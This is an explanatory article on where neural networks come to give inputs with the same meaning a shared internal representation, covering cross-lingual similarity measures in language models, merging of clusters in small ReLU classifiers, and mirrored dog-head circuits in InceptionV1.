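# Where in a neural network inputs with the same meaning come to share a representation

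## What it means for two inputs to share a representation, and how it is measured

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces an intermediate description of the input, a long list of numbers called a representation. A network often gives the same answer to inputs that look nothing alike, such as a sentence and its translation, or a sum in digits and the same sum in words. Somewhere between input and output, its representations of two such inputs may become similar, and researchers have done much recent work to find out where. Part of the interest comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks, as they grow more capable, converge on one shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. Huh and colleagues compared separate networks, but comparing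 two inputs inside a single network requires much the same measuring tools, so the disputes about those tools apply there too.

Three sentences make the question concrete:

- E: "Photosynthesis converts light energy into chemical energy stored in glucose."
- C: "光合作用把光能转化为储存在葡萄糖中的化学能。" (the Chinese translation of E)
- U: "When interest rates rise, borrowing often slows and household spending can weaken."

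Sentences E, U and C come from a set of 64, covering eight topics in eight languages, that dnhkng ran through four language models for *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, a post on a personal blog. E and U share a language but differ in content, while E and C have the same content in different languages and share no characters. A network that grouped inputs by language would place E closer to U, and one that grouped them by content would place E closer to C. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, dnhkng found that content outweighed language from about layer 10 to about layer 45. Closeness can be defined in several ways, however, and a sentence has no single representation because the model keeps a separate list of numbers for each piece of the text.

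### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and looks up a starting list of numbers for every token. In large models that list has thousands of entries. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then carries these lists through its layers, usually a few dozen of them. The list at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, write the change from one layer to the next as

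h(m, ℓ) = h(m, ℓ−1) + f( h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(m, ℓ−1) )

where h(m, ℓ) is the hidden state of token m at layer ℓ. The function f, different for each layer, consists of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a small network (the MLP) that transforms the result. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix, which gives a score for every possible next token.

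The plus sign means that each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, without having to erase what was there before. A hidden state can therefore carry both the meaning of a sentence and the fact that the sentence is in Chinese. The inputs to f stop at m, so a position receives information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The hidden state at the end of E can reflect the whole sentence, while the one at "Photosynthesis" reflects only that word.

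Hidden states form a grid of layers and token positions, so locating a shared representation requires specifying both a layer and a position. Since models differ in their number of layers, researchers often give depth as a fraction, so that layer 16 of 32 is a depth of 0.5. Transformers for images work similarly, with small patches of the picture in place of tokens.

### Three senses of sharing

The weakest claim is that two sets of inputs have neighbourhood similarity. For example, we can record a hidden state at some layer for each of a thousand English sentences and their Chinese translations, then find which sentences in the same language have the closest hidden states to each one. The two sets have neighbourhood similarity if the neighbours of each English sentence are translations of the neighbours of its Chinese counterpart. Because hidden states are only compared within a language,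 the English ones need not be close to the Chinese ones, and the two sets can even come from different networks whose hidden states differ in length.

Coordinate alignment is a stronger property than having similar neighbourhoods. Two sets of hidden states are aligned in this sense when they encode the same content along the same directions, so that a readout trained on one works on the other. Turning a street map upside down leaves every café with the same neighbours, but the rule "north is up" now gives wrong answers. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two properties and gives an example in which only the weaker one holds. Small transformers that learned two artificial languages with a common upper grammar developed similar neighbourhoods for both, but without sentences that mixed the languages, a readout trained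 on one failed on the other.

The question about E, C and U falls between these two properties. If a network kept English and Chinese in separate blocks of its hidden state, E and C would have nothing in common entry by entry, and E would look closer to U even if the neighbourhoods in the two languages matched perfectly. A network that puts E nearer to C must use some of the same coordinates for both languages, but not necessarily for everything it encodes. For example, E and C could be close only because they share a topic, while the network encodes negation along unrelated directions in the two languages.

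The measures above describe where hidden states lie, but not whether the network uses their similarity. Two hidden states are causally interchangeable when swapping one for the other leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged. Coordinate alignment does not guarantee this, because a readout may pick up a direction that no later layer uses. Many such directions could persist in the residual stream, since layers add to it without having to remove what earlier layers wrote.

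Whether two hidden states are interchangeable depends on the task. They might be interchangeable for naming a capital city but not for choosing the language of the answer. Interchangeability is the strongest claim about what a network does, but it does not imply the other two, because a successful swap may depend on one small part of the hidden state while the rest differs. Networks can also agree in function even though their internal representations differ, as in earlier studies cited in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). Correct answers to a question in two languages are therefore no evidence that the two computations shared a representation at any layer.

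### Cosine similarity and the choice of baseline

The simplest tool is cosine similarity, x·y / (|x||y|), which depends only on the angle between two hidden states x and y. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A transformer's hidden states lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts score high, as Ravisankar and colleagues explain. A cosine of 0.8 between E and C is therefore hard to interpret without the cosine between E and U for comparison.

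In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) computed the cosine similarity between each of 5,260 English sentences and its professional Chinese translation at every layer, then subtracted the average cosine of non-matching pairs at the same layer. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) instead divides the mean similarity of translations by the mean similarity of different samples within the non-English language.

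These baselines are not equivalent. A non-matching pair in the scheme of Wu and colleagues joins an English sentence to the wrong Chinese one, so it differs in language as well as in content, and a translation beats it easily. U is a tougher rival for C because it has the language of E on its side. The averages that dnhkng reports for Qwen3.5-27B show how much hangs on this. Translations score 0.902, pairs that differ in both language and content 0.829, and pairs in one language with different content 0.891. Against the easy baseline translations lead by 0.073, and against the hard one by 0.011. (The post describes these figures as centred, that is, with the average hidden state removed, though values this high for unrelated sentences are more typical of uncentred cosines.)

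Ravisankar and colleagues use two pass-or-fail tests instead of raw cosine values. Each item in one of their datasets is a short story with two possible endings, in English and in another language. An item passes the easy test if each version of the story is closer to its own translation than to the translation with the other ending. The strict test also requires each version to be closer to its translation than to the same-language version with the other ending. This is harder to pass because the two same-language versions are identical until the ending. For Hindi at layer 14, 92.9% of items passed the easy test and 64.9% passed the strict one. A claim that translations "are closer" at some layer therefore means little unless it specifies what they are closer than.

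### Comparing whole sets of hidden states

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets at once. Put the hidden states of n English sentences in the rows of a matrix X and those of their translations, in the same order, in the rows of Y. Subtract from each column its mean. In the common linear version,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score reaches 1 when the pairwise similarities within X match those within Y up to scale, and rotating either set leaves it unchanged. So CKA cannot detect coordinate alignment. It is a global measure, in that every pair of items counts, including those far apart.

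The typical error with this measure is that unrelated data score well above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this chance score rises with the ratio of d, the length of a hidden state, to n, the number of items. For pure Gaussian noise the expected score is about d/(n+d), so 1,024 items with hidden states of length 4,096 would score around 0.8 even if X and Y were unrelated. Real hidden states vary along fewer directions, which lowers the chance score but does not bring it to zero.

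Gröger and colleagues found that scores are also inflated when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, because more layers give more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for this, they shuffle the pairing between X and Y many times (200 in their tests) and recompute the reported number each time, including the search for the best layer. They then find the level τ that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. A raw score s becomes (s−τ)/(1−τ), or zero if s is below τ. The same problem arises when researchers ask where representations meet, because picking the layer with the highest score is a search of this kind.

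Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. It compares each item's k nearest neighbours in X with its k nearest in Y. The score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists, averaged over all items. If three of an item's ten neighbours coincide, that item contributes 0.3 to the average. Gröger and colleagues prove that unrelated data score k/(n−1) on average, which is small and does not depend on the length of the hidden states.

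The score depends on the number of items. Koepke and colleagues compared an image network with a text model on pictures and their captions. With k = 10, the score was 0.135 for 1,024 items and 0.008 for 15 million. In a small collection, both networks pick the same neighbours partly because no better match is available. In a large one, the image network finds a car in the same pose, while the text model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their lists of neighbours overlap less. Scores from studies with different numbers of items are therefore not comparable. This is less of a problem for a curve over the layers of one network if every layer is scored on the same items.

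Information Imbalance, which Aldo Glielmo and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses ranks instead of a cut-off at k. Each of the N items has a nearest neighbour in X, and that neighbour has a rank when all the other items are ordered by their distance from the original item in Y. The Information Imbalance from X to Y is the mean of these ranks multiplied by 2/(N−1). Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues apply this measure to translations in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025).

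With N = 101, every item has 100 possible neighbours. If each item's nearest neighbour in X is also its nearest in Y, every rank is 1 and the score is 2/100 × 1 = 0.02. If X and Y are unrelated, ranks from 1 to 100 are equally likely, their mean is 50.5, and the score is 1.01. Low scores therefore mean strong similarity, the reverse of the other measures. When Acevedo and colleagues shuffled their sentence pairs, the score was 1 at every layer, as expected for unrelated sentences.

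Information Imbalance is also asymmetric. If y = x², items with close values of x have close values of y, but items with the same y may have opposite values of x. X therefore predicts Y better than Y predicts X, a difference that symmetric scores such as CKA cannot capture. Because Information Imbalance averages ranks, it can be low even when the mutual-neighbour score is poor. With 1,001 items, a score of 0.1 corresponds to a mean rank of 50, so an item's nearest neighbour in one set may usually fall outside its ten nearest in the other. A low score therefore does not mean that the two sets are nearly identical.

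### Do global and local measures agree?

In 2026 the choice between these measures led to a dispute about the Platonic hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, and that the evidence for convergence in global structure had mostly been an artefact of larger networks.

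*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, whereas mutual nearest neighbours is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours. To separate these differences, the paper introduces a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It joins all n items in each representation into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then calculates the share of the n−1 links that the two trees have in common. This overlap survived the correction and generally grew with model capability. When the distances along the shared links also had to agree, alignment weakened and the trend flattened at both the local and global scales.

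They argue persuasively that distances, more than scale, fail to converge. But the tree is less global than it sounds, because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour (barring ties), and these make up at least half of its links. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is already a coarse grouping, so what Gröger and colleagues call local may be agreement on broad categories. None of these findings supports the idea that two representations match in full detail.

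### Reading the content of a hidden state

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the topic of a sentence, from hidden states. To test for coordinate alignment, they train it on English hidden states and apply it unchanged to Chinese ones. Doshi and colleagues measured alignment in their artificial languages this way. High accuracy on the new language is good evidence that the property lies along common directions, but the evidence is weaker if translation leaves some other cue unchanged, such as a numeral or a name in Latin letters. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a constant offset between the languages can put every Chinese sentence on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary even when the direction is right. An older concern, which applies even within a single language, is that a powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself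 from simpler information in the hidden state. Probing shows that information is available but doesn't test whether the network uses it.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer, applies the model's own output step to it as if it came from the last layer, and lists the most probable tokens. Wu and colleagues write this as softmax(O·h), where h is the hidden state, O is the output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If a Chinese sentence yields English words at a middle layer, that hints at what the hidden state represents.

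But the output step is fitted to the last layer, and earlier layers may encode the same content in a form it cannot decode. The lens is also limited to single tokens, so a concept without a one-token name is hard to detect. Wu and colleagues encountered the first problem in BLOOM, a multilingual model with no dominant language. The nearest tokens in its middle layers were mostly symbols without clear meaning, even though translations were closer together there than unrelated sentences.

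A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that approximates a hidden state as a sum, h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, over a large dictionary of directions d, with nearly all the coefficients a equal to zero. Its training penalises the approximation error and, in the standard version, the size of the coefficients. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by inspecting the inputs on which its coefficient is large. A transcoder has the same sparse form, but it predicts the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input. Because its features approximate the MLP's computation, researchers can trace which features feed into which.

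The overlap between E and C is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either, and the overlap between E and U is calculated the same way. The features only approximate the representation, so this measure misses anything the approximation leaves out. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several narrower ones, which changes the overlap even though the network is the same. A less serious problem is that feature labels tend to be based on the strongest examples, and the same feature may respond to something else when it is weakly active.

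### Swapping hidden states

Activation patching directly tests whether the hidden states of two inputs are causally interchangeable. Researchers run the model on one input and save a hidden state. They then run it on another input, replace the hidden state at the same layer and a corresponding position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue. Ravisankar and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. They copied the hidden state from the English run into the other-language run and checked whether the model then answered correctly.

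A patch can change the answer simply because the copied state carries the letter of the correct option, with no information about the question. To test for this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a state from an unrelated English question whose answer had the same letter. For Italian, patching in the state from the matching English question at layer 14, at the next-to-last token, corrected 68.9% of the failures. In 41.2% of the failures, only the matching question's state worked. The unrelated question's state also corrected the other 27.7%, so those corrections are not evidence of shared meaning, although a study without this control would have counted them as evidence.

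A patch that fails to change the answer is also hard to interpret. Patching one position leaves the original hidden states at all the others, and later layers can still use them through attention. The patched state and the states around it may also form a combination that never occurs in ordinary use.

### Which token stands for the sentence

Most of these tools need one list of numbers per sentence, but the model produces one per token. Researchers commonly use the last token's list, average the lists over tokens, or concatenate several hidden states into one long list. This choice can change the results enough to produce a finding that another choice would not.

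*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) compared factual questions across languages using the hidden state at the last token. Every prompt ended with the equivalent of "The answer is:". In Llama 2 the final colon is usually a separate token, so in most languages the hidden states started from the same symbol and were highly similar from the earliest layers. Japanese and Chinese, which have their own form of colon, did not show this early similarity. It was also lower in BLOOM, which often merges the colon with the preceding word. An early meeting point in this comparison would therefore have reflected shared punctuation rather than shared meaning. Acevedo and colleagues dropped the last two tokens of every sentence in their translation study to avoid the same problem.

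They then compared the three summaries on English and Italian sentences in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The Information Imbalance was lowest in the central layers for all three, but how low it fell depended on the summary. Averages over many tokens gave the strongest similarity, and the last token alone gave a much weaker one. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) found that averaging raised the similarity between paraphrases but lowered it between sentences with the same grammar and different meanings. Concatenation had the opposite effect. An average discards word order, which grammar depends on and paraphrases change freely.

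The effect of patching also depends on token position. In the Italian experiment of Ravisankar and colleagues, patching the last token corrected more answers at later layers, reaching nearly 100% at the final layer, where copying the state amounts to copying the English answer. When the patch was made one token earlier, the effect appeared around layer 14 and dropped sharply in the late layers, because by then the model had already computed its answer in the Italian run.

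## Separate clusters of points with one label, in small classifiers

A small classifier can take two or three numbers as its entire input, so there is no need to choose which token to examine. Two different inputs can also come to have exactly the same representation inside it, and simple arithmetic is enough to find where this happens. The interesting case is a class made up of separate clusters, where every path from one cluster to another leaves the class.

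The smallest example is exclusive-or (XOR). Each input is a pair of numbers, 0 or 1, and its label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Inputs with the same label sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the two labels. A well-known solution comes from the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which Cinar and Gaussier (2020) reproduce in their lecture slides *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*. It has two hidden units:

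h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone.

| Input | Label | Sums before ReLU | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

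Two inputs merge when the network's complete state is the same for both. The label-1 inputs merge as soon as the network adds x₁ and x₂, before it applies ReLU. The label-0 inputs merge later. They are still separate in the hidden layer and merge only at the output, where 2 − 2×1 = 0.

The hidden layer moves the two label-0 inputs further apart, from a distance of 1.41 to 2.24. Each ends up closer to the label-1 state than to the other, so a nearest-neighbour measure would not group them together. Yet they are causally interchangeable, since swapping the hidden state (0, 0) for (2, 1) leaves the output at 0. The hidden layer makes the labels separable by a straight line. Before ReLU, the three distinct points lie on one line with the label-1 point in the middle, and ReLU bends the line at that point.

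Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, gives two other networks for the same problem. The first has hidden units ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.5) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5). Both label-0 inputs produce the sums (−0.5, −0.5), so this time they merge in the first layer. The label-1 inputs map to (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and merge only if the output adds the two units. The second network has a hidden layer of four units followed by a hidden layer of two. Its label-0 inputs map to (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0) in the first hidden layer and merge in the second. All three networks label the four points correctly, so the task alone does not determine the depth at which inputs merge.

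### Operations that merge points

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds constants, and applies an activation function such as ReLU to each entry. W maps two points x and y to the same point whenever W(x − y) = 0. In the textbook network both rows of W are (1, 1), so the layer keeps the sum of the inputs and discards their difference, and W maps (0.3, 0.7) and (0, 1) to the same point. This projection to fewer dimensions always happens when a layer has fewer units than inputs, and it can happen in a wider layer whose rows repeat the same information.

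ReLU merges points by setting negative values to 0. In the textbook network, every input with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 therefore gets the hidden state (0, 0), whether the sum is −3 or −0.5.

Folding takes two steps. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which sends 3 and −3 to the same value. The ReLUs send the two inputs to different points, (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the addition then merges them. Beshkov's second network works this way. Beshkov also proves that a ReLU network can merge points only by flattening a region of its input space or by folding one region onto another. Within a region where the same units are active, the network is a linear map plus a constant, so it can merge two points there only by flattening the region, which includes both projection and zeroing.

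A one-to-one function cannot merge points, because it never sends two of them to the same place. The S-shaped function tanh is one-to-one, and so is leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.2 instead of zeroing them. ReLU never decreases, but it is not one-to-one because it sends every negative number to zero. Networks with one-to-one activations can still merge points through their weights. For example, with leaky ReLU in place of ReLU, the fold above gives 0.8|x|, which still merges x and −x. If the weights are one-to-one as well, the network can shrink the gap between two clusters almost to zero, but it cannot merge them.

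A network may not need to merge clusters to classify them. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that no continuous one-to-one map of the plane to itself can put two concentric circles on opposite sides of a straight line. A wider layer can add a third dimension and raise each point by its distance from the centre, so that a plane separates the circles without any points merging.

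### Why merging is permanent, and how skip connections delay it

If two inputs have exactly the same complete state at one layer, their states also match at every later layer, because each layer performs the same calculation on the same numbers. Nearly equal states can still diverge, because a later layer can magnify a difference of one millionth. States that match only in part can diverge too. In a transformer, the word "bank" can start with the same list of numbers in a sentence about rivers and in one about money, but attention then makes the two lists differ because the other positions in the sentences differ.

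Skip connections add a layer's input to its output, giving x + F(x). If F returns the same result for two inputs x and y, their new states still differ by x − y. To merge them, the layer must cancel that difference exactly, with F(x) − F(y) = −(x − y). A single layer can do this for x and −x, since x + ReLU(−2x) = |x|. No layer can do it if F always changes by less than its input does. A network with skip connections can therefore compute a shared result for two inputs early and merge their states much later, or never. The residual stream of a transformer is a series of such connections.

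### What width and depth allow

The decision region for a label is the set of all inputs that receive it. If the textbook XOR network assigns label 1 to outputs above 0.5, its label-0 region has two pieces, x₁ + x₂ < 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, with a strip of label 1 between them. Nguyen and colleagues show in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) that every decision region is a single piece if no layer is wider than the one before it, the activation is one-to-one like leaky ReLU, and the weight matrices have full rank (no redundant rows).

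Working backwards from the output shows why. The final step assigns each label a convex region of the last hidden layer, and a convex region is always in one piece. Undoing a one-to-one activation cannot split that piece, and undoing a projection only extends it along the directions the projection removed. For example, a leaky-ReLU network that satisfies these conditions cannot learn to recognise nine discs surrounded by another class, because its region for the discs would have to cross the surrounding class to connect them.

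The textbook XOR network has two inputs and two hidden units, so it meets the width limit, but it breaks both other conditions. The redundant rows alone are enough to allow two pieces, because both hidden units receive only the sum x₁ + x₂, and two units are a wide layer for one number. With leaky ReLU, the same weights give outputs of 0.4, 1, 1 and 0, which a threshold of 0.5 separates correctly.

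A deep network can fold its input repeatedly. For example, a layer can double any x between 0 and 0.5 and send any x between 0.5 and 1 to 2 − 2x. This layer sends both 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.2, so one fold merges them. It sends 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8, which a second identical layer sends to 0.4. Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, use this construction in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, five layers of four units fold 1,024 small squares onto one, while a single layer with the same 20 units folds only 100. They prove that the number of pieces in a decision region can grow exponentially with the number of units if depth is unlimited, but only polynomially at a fixed depth. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that training finds them.

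### Counting clusters layer by layer

Naitzat and colleagues used Betti numbers to describe the shape of each class in trained networks. β₀ counts separate pieces, β₁ counts loops, and β₂ counts enclosed voids. A disc has the Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0), and the surface of a doughnut (1, 2, 1).

They built three datasets with known shapes. In the simplest, nine discs of one class fill the holes in a larger disc of the other, so the first class has nine pieces and the second has one piece with nine loops. Another has nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, with one ring of each pair in each class. The third has nine nested sets, each with a sphere of one class between a larger sphere and a ball, both of the other class. For every design, they trained at least 30 networks to perfect accuracy on the training data and an error of about 0.01% on new points. Most had 15 units per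 layer and up to ten layers.

They counted the pieces at a layer by linking each point to its nearest neighbours within the class (14 for the discs) and counting the connected groups. They chose the number of neighbours that gave the correct count for the input, then kept that number fixed across layers.

The number of pieces decreased over the layers in every dataset. In a smaller example with five discs and three units per layer, the counts at layers 2 to 8 were 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1. As in the XOR network, clusters of one class came together at different depths. On the disc data, narrow networks reduced the number of pieces sooner than wide ones, but on the other two datasets networks of width 15 and 50 differed little. The loops in the interlocked rings lasted longest.

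ReLU networks simplified their data fastest, followed by leaky ReLU and then tanh. Naitzat and colleagues attribute this to ReLU being many-to-one, whereas tanh is one-to-one and can merge points only through rounding errors. That explanation is incomplete, because leaky ReLU is also one-to-one and was still faster than tanh. Merging points through rounding is also hard, since every unit in the layer must round to the same value for both inputs. Much of the simplification more likely happened because clusters came close enough for the neighbour links to join them, which does not require any points to merge.

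They also found that shallow networks left most of the simplification to their final layers, while deeper ones spread it more evenly. From this they concluded that early layers mainly stretch and bend the data. Their results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fit that conclusion less well. They trained ten-layer networks to distinguish zeros from other digits and added up the Betti numbers of the zeros:

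| Activation | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 88 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 340 | 108 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The first ReLU layer alone removed 326 of the 525. These figures also depend on how far apart two points can be and still count as connected. The table uses a distance of 1.5. At 3.5, the total was already 1 at the input, leaving nothing to simplify. The number of clusters is known for the nine discs but not for the handwritten zeros, so it can't be used to choose the right distance for the zeros.

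### Clusters that touch and clusters that only come close

Beshkov's method doesn't require choosing a distance, because it works out which inputs a ReLU network maps to exactly the same state. It first divides the input space into regions where the same units are active. For a data point in one region, it then solves linear equations and inequalities to check whether another region contains a point with the same state.

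Beshkov repeated the three experiments with somewhat different samples and 30 networks per dataset. Counts based on neighbours fell quickly, as before, but counts based on exact gluing fell much more slowly. In a separate test on nested spheres with alternating labels, an example network glued regions together only in its last layer.

The method can make merging look later than it is, because it ignores regions that contain no data and so can miss some gluing. It can also make merging look earlier, by counting a match with a point that would never occur in the data. The size of the gap between the two curves is therefore uncertain, but the gap is in the direction we would expect if clusters approach each other well before they touch.

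*Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (Shaw, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used neighbour links to study the nine discs, so the same caution applies. Predictive coding networks repeatedly adjust the states of neighbouring layers until they are consistent with each other, and can run in reverse to reconstruct an input from a label. In those with eight hidden layers, the separate pieces merged 3.6 layers later on average than in ordinary networks of the same shape and accuracy. A plausible reason is that reconstruction needs the details that merging destroys. This fits with the finding that designs that merged later had lower reconstruction error (a correlation of −0.58). But larger networks also merged later (correlations of 0.72 to 0.79), so size may account for part of the link with reconstruction.

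### Exact merging in larger models

The textbook XOR network merges its label-1 inputs only because its weights are exactly equal. If the weight on x₂ in the first unit were 1.001 instead of 1, the two inputs would give sums of 1 and 1.001 there, and their hidden states would differ. Training almost never produces exactly equal weights, so this merging is fragile. Merging by setting negative sums to zero is more robust. In Beshkov's first network, the label-0 sums are well below zero, so both hidden states stay at (0, 0) when the weights change slightly.

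*Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets* (Li, Zhang and Malik, 2019) shows how much zeroing lets inputs to a trained network differ while still producing the same state. To match a given image's first-layer state, another image must produce the same sum in every active unit, but can produce any sum of zero or less in the inactive units. The paper's MNIST network had 784 input pixels and 256 units in its first hidden layer. Even if all 256 were active, an image could vary along at least 528 dimensions without changing that state, although limits on pixel values restrict how far.

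They then started from an image of a different digit and searched for images whose state nearly matched that of a 7. The five images they found did not look like 7s, but the network classified 2,000 random blends of them as 7 with a confidence of 1.0. In VGG-16, a much larger image classifier, they altered a picture of a church to match the state of a cleaver. The network classified all 2,000 blends as cleavers, with an average probability of 0.80. These results show that inputs can share a state without sharing a meaning, but since an optimiser constructed the images, they are no evidence that ordinary photographs of one object come to share a state.

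*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that language models, by contrast, almost never produce the same final hidden state at the last token for two different prompts. With smooth activations, the distance between the two states varies smoothly with the model's weights. That distance is zero either for all weights or only for a set so thin that random starting weights miss it with probability one. The first case is impossible because at least one choice of weights separates the prompts. Gradient descent does not move the weights into the thin set. The proof does not cover ReLU, or quantization, which rounds numbers to save memory.

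In billions of comparisons across six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same hidden state. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distances between prompts' states grew with depth, though hidden states tend to get longer in later layers, which increases all distances. The cluster counts found in small classifiers may not apply to transformers. For the transformer in *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026), curves showing the number of connected pieces at each distance kept much the same shape from layer to layer.

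The hidden states of the photosynthesis sentence E and its Chinese translation C will therefore almost certainly never become identical in a language model of this kind, however similar they get. The model can still choose the same next token for both prompts, because that choice depends only on which token scores highest. Likewise, the label-0 inputs of the textbook XOR network have different hidden states, but the output step ignores the difference.

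## Photographs of the same kind of object, in image networks

A photograph of a dog facing left and one of a dog facing right may not match at a single pixel, yet an image network gives both the same label. Researchers have used two methods to look for where in the network such photographs come to share a representation. Some trace individual units and the weights between them. Others check which photographs produce similar hidden states across a whole layer. The two methods give different depths, even in networks of the same design.

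### Dog heads facing left and right

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Each of its units applies one small grid of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of where its pattern occurs. The network sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. *Summit* (2019) lists the network's nine main layers in order as mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b.

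Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, followed dog heads through four of these layers:

- In mixed3b, the second layer, two mirrored pathways begin. This layer contains detectors for simple patterns with a direction, such as fur that parts a particular way.
- In mixed4a, separate units respond to heads facing left and heads facing right.
- In mixed4b, another mirrored pair responds to a head joined to a neck, again with one unit for each direction. A different unit in this layer already responds to heads facing either way.
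- In mixed4c, the fifth layer, units respond to both pathways.

So the two directions do not meet at a single depth. Plain heads have a common detector one layer before heads with necks do.

The main evidence comes from the weights. Any two units in neighbouring layers are connected by a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the earlier unit fires at a given position, a positive weight there raises the later unit's activation and a negative weight lowers it. Each head-with-neck unit has positive weights from the matching head detector only on the side of the neck where the head should be. The left and right pathways also have negative weights to each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Where the pathways join, both head detectors have positive weights in regions that extend from the centre in opposite directions, so that the snouts land on the same point.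 Olah and colleagues show in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) that one set of these weights is roughly the mirror image of the other.

An idealised version takes three lines. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one position:

left = ReLU(l − r)

right = ReLU(r − l)

either = left + right

A left-facing head with l = 1 and r = 0 gives the oriented units the values (1, 0), and a right-facing head gives them (0, 1). The last unit is 1 in both cases and 0 when the evidence for the two directions is equal, which is why Olah and colleagues describe the circuit as somewhat like XOR. The last unit's value is |l − r|, the same fold |x| as in the small classifiers.

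Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the network learned to treat the two cases separately, because it could have used something simpler, such as a detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They note, though, that some parts of the head also influence the later detectors directly, bypassing both pathways. Their weights are also slightly simplified, because many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate step with its own ReLU, and they leave out this ReLU when they multiply the weights together.

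Weights show how a circuit could work, and an intervention can test whether the network relies on it. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is good evidence that the separate pathway matters, but showing that left-facing and right-facing dogs are causally interchangeable after the pathways join would require swapping their later states.

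A unit can respond to two inputs without representing them as the same thing. InceptionV1 has a unit in mixed4e that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It also has a clean car detector in mixed4c, but the next layer spreads that detector's output over several units that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units, since cars and dogs seldom appear together and later layers can separate them again. Judged only by its activations, such a unit looks much like the one that joins left-facing and right-facing heads. To distinguish them, we have to look at how later layers use their outputs.

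Mixed4c probably still represents direction, alongside units that ignore it, such as the shared dog-head detector. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found features in mixed4b for animals on the left or right of the picture, or facing left or right, which feed into a more general animal feature. It also found very similar features in mixed4b and mixed4c, which suggests that information about direction persists in mixed4c. However, these features mix the direction an animal faces with its position in the picture.

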